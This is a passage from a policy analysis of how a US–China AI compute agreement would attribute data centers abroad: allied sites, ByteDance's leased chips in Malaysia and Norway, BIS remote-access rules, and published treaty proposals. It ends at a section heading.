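Few companies would have had to move anything at first. CSIS cites industry data showing that over half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and over three-quarters in Tier 1. Oracle was an exception because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit.

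### Export control and parity

The Framework combined four of the five counting rules described earlier. Its country caps counted chips by territory. Its company limits counted them by owner, traced to the ultimate parent, and then divided each owner's chips by location. The Framework also treated Tier 1 as a bloc and had a limited user rule, which required buyers in Tier 1 to promise not to rent companies from outside Tier 1 enough capacity to train a very advanced model.

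Washington wrote the Framework to control exports, and it lacked several things a parity treaty would need. It set no figure for China's own compute and covered only chips subject to American export rules, so it would have missed a Huawei cluster in Shenzhen. Its percentage limits would have let the American total grow indefinitely as long as half of it stayed in the United States. The bureau had no plan to publish totals for the 18 partners, although sellers had to send it a certificate for any Tier 1 buyer whose purchases reached about 16,000 H100-equivalents. For Tier 2, the bureau would have added up licenses and purchase orders, which record what companies bought and may differ from what is running.

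A Chinese negotiator could still cite the Framework against any American claim that compute can't be counted by both location and headquarters. The Framework is good evidence that American officials could write rules for such a count. But companies never had to comply with it, so it provides no evidence that officials could have carried out the count.

### Objections, repeal and replacement

Allies complained at once. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the limits on some EU members and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Framework had put 10 EU countries in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* pointed out that this split the EU's internal market, because a company could buy freely for a site in Germany but faced a cap across the border in Poland. CSIS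 expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted, but it was more worried that Tier 2 countries would gradually move away from American technology and build a modest AI industry together.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the Framework and would not enforce it. The rule stayed on the books, though many people took the announcement for a repeal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the order not to enforce the Framework was also a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Framework remained legally in effect. The department did not formally repeal it until November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule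 (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

A possible replacement would have been harder on allies than the original rule. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a draft reported in March 2026. Under it, even the 18 partners would have needed prior approval to buy more than 1,000 GB300 chips, and buyers of 200,000 or more would in effect have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The draft was not final, according to the article.

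The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, has a narrower aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop buyers from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide significant compute to companies with Chinese parents. The rule also restores the country-based licensing that applied before 2025 and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries for which a license is required. In those five, buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale.

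Under the Framework, a Japanese cloud company and an American one could both have applied for approval to build in Malaysia, with the same 7% limit. Now the American company is exempt and the Japanese one needs a license. In 2025 Washington mainly distinguished a group of allies from other countries, but in these five countries it now favors only American companies.

The government also promotes exports through the American AI Exports Program, which invited companies between April and June 2026 to propose packages of AI technology for foreign customers, according to the Federal Register. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Calls AI Wizards to Export American Brainpower Globally* reports that an American company must lead each group, and that the Commerce Department will presume a package is American enough if at least 51% of its hardware value is US content. The program and separate deals, such as the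 one with the Emirates, have replaced uniform caps.

### The case for counting allies as American

China could begin by citing American policy to argue that allied data centers belong in the American total. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative is a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, based on the view that no member can make AI hardware alone. Its signatories include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. The administration's 2025 National Security Strategy adds $35 trillion of allied and partner economies to America's $30 trillion to reach more than half the world economy.

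Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a "compute coalition", a loose network of democracies that would build and govern AI infrastructure together. They argue that the United States is running short of grid capacity and of public support for data centers, and that Canada, northern Europe and Australia have energy it could use. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, recommends enlisting Britain and Australia as trusted partners in the most advanced AI, partly to overcome the same American bottlenecks. These proposals give China its best argument for counting allied data centers toward the American total, because American companies that can build in allied countries when they run out of power at home could also build there when they reach a treaty limit.

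American law also reaches allied clouds through American companies and export rules on chips made abroad. The Framework would have extended those rules to some AI models. A German company that used chips covered by the rules to train a very large model, and kept the model private, might have needed American permission to send it to another country.

Chinese official statements object to American-led groups. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, for example, opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. But no Chinese official is known to have said that allied data centers belong in an American total, as Soviet negotiators said of allied missiles in the first SALT talks. Beijing has reasons to avoid that claim. Making it would suggest to European governments that China regards them as American dependents, while China is trying to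 keep them from joining American controls. It would also invite Washington to count the data centers of countries that joined China's AI cooperation organization toward China's total.

### The case against

Allied governments make their own decisions about AI, as Britain and France said they did about their missiles. According to Rhodium Group, the Biden administration tried hard to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing chipmaking machines in Chinese fabs. By early 2025 both had restricted spare parts and upgrades, but neither would ban servicing, which worked in China's favor. If Washington could not persuade two of its closest partners to do that, it could hardly promise China that they would keep to a limit on data centers.

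Some allies also want compute so that they depend less on the United States. Egan notes that even close allies have called for AI compute from non-American suppliers. France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a joint data center project worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has urged middle powers to form their own coalitions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' worries about American reliability understandable, although they think American technology remains indispensable. They suggest that a country with even a few percent of the world's compute could gain leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. An ally could use that leverage against Washington as well as Beijing.

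Pax Silica creates no claim on its members' data centers, and membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore signed the declaration and is now one of the five countries with new license requirements. Washington could stop Nvidia from supplying the JUPITER supercomputer but, as with Taiwan's fabs, has no right to take it over for American use. Allied governments, like those in the Gulf, could close American-owned sites in their territory.

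These arguments are weak for an American company's own data centers in Sweden or Japan, because the company can use them for its own models and the Framework already included them in its total. The arguments are much stronger for local clouds and strongest for state-funded machines. An owner rule would separate these three groups without a list of allies. It would need to be paired with a user rule, because otherwise an American company at its limit could rent the same chips from a local owner. The owner rule could also work in America's favor at home. If an Amsterdam company ran a site in New Jersey for an American customer, those chips would count as Dutch.

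Neither rule would cover an ally that trained a powerful model on its own chips and gave it to the United States. A non-circumvention clause like the one in SALT II could forbid the parties from evading their limits by obtaining models from an ally's computers. Inspectors would find the clause hard to enforce, because a model can be copied without moving any chips.

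## Chinese companies' computing outside China

Chinese companies also use AI chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. American export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so ByteDance (the parent of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent have used them in countries that could import them. Renting computing power abroad had become crucial for Chinese AI developers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. If Chinese negotiators asked the United States to count American companies' data centers in Sweden or Japan, American negotiators would ask about ByteDance's chips in Malaysia.

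### Owning, leasing and renting

A Chinese company can own chips abroad through a subsidiary, lease a whole cluster that a local company runs for it, or rent capacity from a cloud company. The largest well-documented plan is a lease. ByteDance intended to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A company called Aolani Cloud would own and operate the chips, which would come in 500 racks of 72 and cost about $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the rate used earlier for the Gulf, the cluster would have

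36,000 × 2.5 = 90,000 H100-equivalents

Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, but all its hardware was worth only about $100 million. The new cluster would cost 25 times as much, and it was unclear who was paying for it. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, still described the cluster as a plan, which Reuters could not verify. ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips for research outside China and for customers around the world. Anyone counting compute by user would have to decide whether a customer in Jakarta who queries a ByteDance model is using Chinese or Indonesian compute.

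ByteDance's arrangement in Norway is closer to ordinary cloud rental. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, is a customer of Nscale, a British cloud company with a data center in Norway. The B200s are equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so in practice the arrangement is not clearly distinct from leasing a cluster.

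There is less public evidence that Chinese subsidiaries own the newest American chips abroad, probably because selling to them has required an American license since 2023. The closest case is a ByteDance data center project at the port of Pecém in Brazil. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reports that the company is considering a second phase and looking for developers. A developer might then own the building and ByteDance the servers.

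The company that owns a data center, the one that operates the chips in it and the one that uses them can all be different. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The data center belonged to a third company, YTL. An inspector who knew only that YTL owned the building would have had no reason to connect it with Alibaba.

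### How much there is

There does not seem to be a reliable public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies use abroad. Adding up ByteDance's reported deals gives a rough idea. Besides the Malaysian and Norwegian chips, the company was considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia:

36,000 + 7,000 + 2,000 = 45,000 chips, or 112,500 H100-equivalents

Most of those chips were planned but not running, and new American restrictions may have stopped some of them. But the sum leaves out everything that Alibaba, Tencent and smaller companies use. The real total could easily be several times higher, or much lower if the Malaysian cluster never arrived.

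Broader figures are little help in measuring Chinese companies' computing abroad. In the survey of data centers outside the United States described earlier, Chinese companies operated 5% of the projects by value. That figure would miss the Malaysian and Norwegian chips, because Aolani and Nscale are the operators. Malaysia's trade minister put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), but much of that capacity is for other work or does not exist yet. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the full amount would power 11.75 million B200s, nearly twice the number of Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) that Nvidia shipped worldwide in the year to the third quarter of 2025. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved electricity well ahead of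 demand, half of it for Chinese clients, but an anonymous estimate of reserved electricity would be a poor starting point for a treaty.

The total is also changing quickly. Free Malaysia Today reported in December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* says that Nvidia has told partners in the region it is temporarily suspending shipments. If Alibaba gave up 50,000 H100-equivalents in Johor and installed the same amount in China, China's total would rise by 50,000 in a count by territory but stay the same in a count by user. American restrictions on renting could therefore make China look stronger under a treaty that counts compute by territory.

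### Which companies count as Chinese

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has to decide when to treat a company abroad as Chinese. Its main test for AI chips is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips if either headquarters is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. They therefore need one to sell the chips to Spring in Singapore, just as they do to sell them to ByteDance in Beijing. Aolani did not fall under this test, since no public report identifies it as a ByteDance subsidiary.

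The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, uses a percentage instead. It extends the restrictions on companies that Washington has blacklisted to any company in which they own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are added together:

30% + 25% = 55%, so the restrictions apply

30% + 15% = 45%, so they don't

The rule would have done little about ByteDance, which was not on the relevant blacklists, according to Tom's Hardware.

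In November 2025 BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The US government has therefore been willing to bargain over how it treats subsidiaries. A compute treaty would need its own definition of ownership, because otherwise either government could change the count by amending its regulations.

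Whether ByteDance counts as Chinese could depend on the test a treaty uses. The company has said that global investors own about 60% of it, so a treaty that assigned companies by the nationality of their majority shareholders might not count it as Chinese, even though its headquarters are in Beijing. A headquarters test would count it as Chinese and is simpler to apply, but it can misclassify a company that moves its head office and leaves its management and engineers where they were.

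Chains of partial ownership raise a further question. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Malaysian operator, multiplying the stakes gives it

60% × 60% = 36% of the operator

It may still control both companies through its majority votes. A treaty could count all, 36% or none of the operator's chips as China's. Assigning all of them to whoever has control would best fit the purpose of the count, because a company that controls a cluster can use all of it.

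### American rules on remote access

Until November 2026, American law mostly restricted where chips went and who received them, not who rented them. BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Nvidia defended the Malaysian deal on this basis, telling Tom's Hardware that the rules let companies build and operate clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

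The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the headquarters test to renting from data centers anywhere in the world. BIS calls this a logical extension of its controls on shipments. The license requirement starts when a data center gives companies with Chinese parents access to more than 12 million TPP, the AI Diffusion Framework's unit of processing performance. In H100s, the threshold is

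12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Norwegian rental is between six and seven times that size, and the planned Malaysian cluster more than 100 times.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up capacity across data centers that share work through a network. It also covers later changes of use, so a data center that starts by serving Malaysian banks needs a license if it later provides that much compute to ByteDance. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The firm also describes some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments as contestable.

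The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a person sees next. ByteDance's business depends heavily on these systems. If it used 3,000 of its 5,000 H100-equivalents in Norway to recommend videos and 2,000 to train a new model, a treaty with the same exemption would count only the 2,000. Inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing as well as who was renting them, and ByteDance could switch the chips between tasks without moving them.

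In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access under the 2018 export control law. A statute would be harder to reverse than the BIS rule, which a later administration could withdraw, as the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework. Neither the statute nor the rule would oblige China to accept the American definition of a user in a treaty.

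### Applying the counting rules

ByteDance's sites abroad would end up in different totals under the three most likely rules. The Brazilian project has no published chip count, so the example assumes 30,000 H100-equivalents belonging to a ByteDance subsidiary:

| Site | H100-equivalents | By territory | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, subsidiary owns the chips | 30,000 (assumed) | Neither | China | China |
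| Malaysia, lease from Aolani | 90,000 (planned) | Neither | Neither | China |
| Norway, rental from Nscale | 5,000 | Neither | Neither, if Nscale owns the chips | China |
| China's total from the three | | 0 | 30,000 | 125,000 |

An owner rule would count about a quarter of this compute as Chinese. As in the Gulf, the result would depend on whether the user had bought the chips or leased them. The rule would count an American cloud company's chips in Singapore as American, so the company might stop renting them to Chinese customers to save the US allowance for its own models.

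The American government would probably like to count Chinese companies' compute by user, as its new rule in effect does, and American companies' compute by territory. It could justify leaving out American sites abroad, such as those in the Gulf, by arguing that foreign governments might seize them. A Chinese negotiator could make a stronger version of this argument about the chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia, because the United States can stop Nvidia from replacing them and could end the rental by refusing a license. It would be odd for Washington to count these chips against China's allowance while reserving the right to take them away. Beijing would have its own double standard if it wanted to exclude leased chips from the Chinese total but include American companies' foreign sites in the American one.

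If both had to accept the same rule, the better choice for each would depend on figures that nobody has. Write U and C for American and Chinese compute at home, and u and c for what each country's companies use abroad. Leaving aside foreign customers at home, the two ratios are

by territory: U / C

by user: (U + u) / (C + c)

The user rule gives a higher ratio than the territorial rule when u / c is greater than U / C. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents at home and China has 2 million, a ratio of 5:1, and American companies use another 3 million abroad. If Chinese companies use 500,000 abroad, the user rule raises the ratio to 5.2:1 (13 / 2.5). If they use 1 million, the user rule lowers it to about 4.3:1 (13 / 3).

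The choice is clearer under a parity treaty that limits both sides to 5 million. The user rule would use up 3 million of the American allowance and at most 1 million of the Chinese one. China might therefore do better to let its own leases count in exchange for counting American companies' foreign sites.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector could begin with company registers. The Wall Street Journal learned from company documents that Aolani was set up in late 2023 and had a Cayman Islands holding structure. Registers can help show whether an operator is a Chinese company's subsidiary, though some countries don't publish ultimate owners' names. Registers would not have shown that Aolani's main planned cluster was for ByteDance, or who was financing it. A treaty could require operators above a certain size to declare their ultimate owners and large lenders, since a lender with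 a claim on the chips may end up owning them.

Leases and accounts would provide more information for a count by user. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for an American share sale, and Spring appeared in a supporting document only as a significant customer, according to Morales. An inspector with the contract could see how many chips Spring rented and for how long. Operators would resist publishing their prices and customers, but inspectors would need only the customer's parent company, the number and type of chips, and the dates.

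Chips are harder to locate than buildings, because trucks can move them. Inspectors could check serial numbers in person against shipping records. The United States and Singapore are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company related to Speedmatrix, diverted Nvidia chips to China, so a treaty could not assume that chips stay where the paperwork places them. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. One method is to send a chip a coded request and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

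distance = 200 × time for the round trip / 2

A reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. That could help rule out a move from Malaysia to China, but it could not distinguish Johor from Singapore, which is across a strait. Confusing the two would not change a count of American and Chinese compute by territory, since neither place is in the US or China.

A count by user depends most on knowing who the customers are. The new American rule already requires data centers to check whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers, and treaty inspectors could use the records of those checks. But operators collect these records to comply with American export law, and China would be unlikely to accept a count that depended on its rival's enforcement files. An independent auditor could check the contracts and give both governments only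 the totals. The auditor would need the same access to American companies' customers abroad, because otherwise China would reveal its companies' business and get nothing in return.

### Malaysia as a host

Malaysia has strong reasons to avoid being counted on either side. Mustaffa reports that data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, followed by China and Singapore. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes how American and Chinese technology companies are both spending billions of dollars on data centers there. A list of "Chinese facilities" in Johor would make the Malaysian government look like a host for China's strategic assets and could frighten off American investors.

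In practice Malaysia has gone along with American restrictions. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix. The Malaysian trade ministry then had the country's investment authority tell data center operators not to host those companies, lease them space or serve them. The government has also said that data centers must comply with American chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It had little choice, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia might still reject a treaty that labeled buildings on its soil as Chinese, especially one it had no part in negotiating.

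The counting rule would also affect Malaysia's income. Under a territorial rule, American and Chinese companies that reached their limits at home could keep building in Johor, so the treaty would bring Malaysia business. A user rule would remove that advantage and cap how much computing customers in Malaysia's two largest foreign markets could rent. Recent restrictions suggest that the industry is sensitive to such limits. Even before BIS issued its rule, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

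A treaty could avoid some of Malaysia's objections by listing companies instead of countries. China would declare that ByteDance used, say, 95,000 H100-equivalents abroad, and the published total would not mention Malaysia or Norway. Inspectors would still need to know the locations and get permission to visit. Malaysia's investment authority could collect customer records and admit an auditor under Malaysian law. Malaysia could then present this as regulation of its own industry, much as West Germany presented the end of its Pershing 1As as a German decision. But Malaysia could stop cooperating at any time, and the United States and China would then have to estimate what ByteDance was using there.

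## How published proposals for AI agreements treat other countries

A compute ratio would need a rule for ByteDance's chips in Malaysia. The AI agreements that researchers have proposed so far mostly avoid this problem because they limit what anyone may do with AI chips and set no total for each country. The researchers mainly want to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which they consider dangerous wherever someone builds it. Their proposals still need rules for who joins, what inspectors count, what happens to chips in third countries, and what to do if a country outside the agreement builds its own system.

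### Eight proposals and no national shares

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals. They sorted the measures into 34 categories, and none of these is a national share or ratio. A selection shows what the proposals have instead:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
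| Tracking of newly made chips | 6 |
| Kill switches | 4 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |
| Limits on non-members' cloud access | 1 |

The survey covers enforcement but not the rules that parties would commit to, so it could miss a national share written into one of the proposals. It also omits sovereignty, which matters most to host countries. A register of chip locations would supply much of the data needed to count compute by territory, so negotiators could add a ratio to most of these proposals later.

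Public data on who owns AI chips are currently much more complete than data on where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million, about 17% of the total, belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. The data centers Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips. Epoch searched only for large sites, and governments could find many more, but a count by territory would start with much less public data than a count by owner.

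### Limiting training runs instead of countries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and has 15 treaty articles with a commentary on each. Any state could join the agreement. An Executive Council would run it by consensus, and the council's first two members would be the United States and China.

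The main limit is on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, in each training run. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal everywhere. That is a severe limit, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

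To enforce the limit, the agreement would give each member 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site that inspectors could visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, according to the proposal, so small clusters outside these sites would be of little use for a banned run.

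The same arithmetic explains why the draft has no national ratio. At that speed, 10 million H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two minutes, and 2 million would take about eight minutes. No real training job could use so many chips efficiently, but the example shows how little a 5:1 lead matters when both countries must stop at the same limit.

The Washington naval treaty limited both the size of each new battleship and the total tonnage of each navy. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has an equivalent of the first limit but not the second. Under it, the United Arab Emirates would declare the Abu Dhabi campus because it is on Emirati territory, and inspectors would check what the chips were doing, without anyone having to decide whether the chips were American.

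But the number of chips still matters for running existing models, which the draft allows. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's, so with equally good models the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Scher and colleagues thought it acceptable to keep running existing models partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. That assumption looks weaker now. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Parrack describes the concern as AIs helping to build more capable successors. If running models speeds up research, each government will want to know how many chips the other has, and they will again argue over whose chips count.

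A production cap could also bring back the question of whose compute counts. The draft lets the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, but has no formula for dividing them. If the cap were 3 million, the United States and China would have to settle how many chips each could buy, how many went to everyone else, and whether an American company's purchases for Abu Dhabi counted toward the US share.

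### What the draft demands of non-members

A country could stay out of a US-China ratio and carry on as before, but a universal limit would have to cover every country, because a single large training run anywhere would defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford publication about what mid-sized economies could do together, offers some support for this. It concludes that Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably pool enough compute to produce leading models in the next few years, though keeping up would take much more investment.

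The draft starts by cutting off supply to non-members. Only members could own or operate AI chips in significant numbers, and they would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to anyone else. Chips made with a 28-nanometer or newer process would need authorization, including many used in products that have nothing to do with AI. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. A ban on these rentals appears only as a possible further step, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the draft's measures.

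If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centers. Other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, provided it was necessary and proportionate. The rule would also apply to members, including the United States and China.

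A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If enforced, this rule would prevent a host country from changing sides and keeping its chips. The Emirates, for example, could not leave the agreement and keep the chips in Abu Dhabi. But the paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

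Members outside the council would have little say. They could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them. A French company training a medium-sized model would need permission from both the United States and China. In the 1980s, France refused even to have its missiles counted in a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The draft would go further by restricting what French companies could do in France.

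Scher and colleagues reply that governments will accept these terms once they understand the danger. Members would also get access to chips, and the council could admit other powerful states. For Taiwan, they suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. These answers are reasonable if most leaders fear extinction, which Scher and colleagues admit they do not yet. The same answers would persuade few governments that mainly wanted to prevent a breakdown in relations between the superpowers.

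### Plan A and its observers

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, recommends an agreement called "Plan A" and describes it through a story. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who helped with the plan's text, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centers that each side can audit. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 hidden out of the 20.2 million in Epoch's figure. The governments would then raise the permitted ability of AI models together, at the same rate.

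The result is parity in what the best models can do, which is different from parity in compute. The planners do worry about relative size. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the gap would widen every year by a factor of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25, and after ten years by

1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

Astral Codex Ten describes monitored economic zones as the remedy. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* that governments would also auction permits for scarce automation capacity. An auction without national quotas would give most of the new capacity to the richest bidders, many of them probably American.

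Other countries would join later as observers with almost no vote. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes their participation as a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project assumes 87% of the world's AI compute in 2026 is in the United States and 11% in China, which leaves about 2% elsewhere. On those figures, counting all of that 2% as American would raise the US-China ratio only from 7.9:1 to 8.1:1.

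The observers matter far more as suppliers, and here the plan looks too confident. Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan have each resisted American demands about chipmaking, yet Astral Codex Ten places all the important chip designers and factories in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman makes this objection at more length in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Their leverage would grow under Plan A, because joint control of the chip supply couldn't work without them.

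### Chinese data centers in Canada, American ones in Mongolia

Plan A would make each side's data centers easy for the other to destroy. According to Friedman, China would put data centers in Canada, next to the United States, and the United States would put some in Mongolia, next to China. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its compute but would expect to lose its own in return. The planners call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Scher and colleagues mention a similar way to make withdrawal harder but left it out of their draft. Members would move important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it.

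In the Gulf and Malaysia, companies chose sites for power, land, money or access to chips. Here the planners choose a site because the owner can't defend it, so its location is a poor guide to whose capacity it is. Suppose that American companies own and use 4 million H100-equivalents in Mongolia, and Chinese companies own and use 1 million in Canada. Leaving aside everything at home, the totals in millions would be:

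| Counting rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or user | 4 | 1 |
| Territory | 0 | 0 |
| Territory, with Canada in an American bloc | 1 | 0 |
| Which side could more easily destroy the chips | 1 | 4 |

A territorial count would miss all 5 million chips. Adding Canada to an American bloc would be worse, because it would credit the United States with China's chips. Counting chips by who has the power to destroy them would assign every chip to the wrong side and turn a 4:1 American lead into a Chinese one. The arrangement therefore needs to count chips by owner or user and record their location separately to show how much each side has at risk.

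Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores that they are sovereign states. His objection seems right. Canada would host targets for its closest ally to attack, and both hosts could cut the power or demand payment for leaving it on. Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers have already shown governments that hosting another country's computers can expose them to attack. West Germany, by contrast, removed a target from its soil when it gave up its Pershing 1A missiles.

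Friedman also doubts that vulnerability would produce stability. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic on the forum LessWrong gives a reason. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China would have less to lose even with equal numbers of chips at risk, and might gain by destroying both sides' compute. The critic adds that radar can show when missiles are in the air, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

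### Who settles a disagreement

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A details how to monitor and punish but gives no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees. More generally, a practice is banned everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

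The critic argued that governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling each dispute by raw power. A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought even a loose arrangement with open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present. The critic answered that the looseness was an obstacle, because each government would be putting its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing the rules. This is a fair point about whether governments would sign, though the co-author may still be right that a loose agreement would be better than none.

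Third countries make a voting rule harder to write. If each had a vote, China would worry about being outvoted by America's allies, a concern much like the one behind the Soviet doctrine of equal security. If none had a vote, Canada would have no say over when someone could destroy a data center on its soil. Compute would be an obvious part of any measure of clout, so weighting votes by clout would again require negotiators to decide which compute to attribute to which country.

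### Whether AI can be counted like missiles

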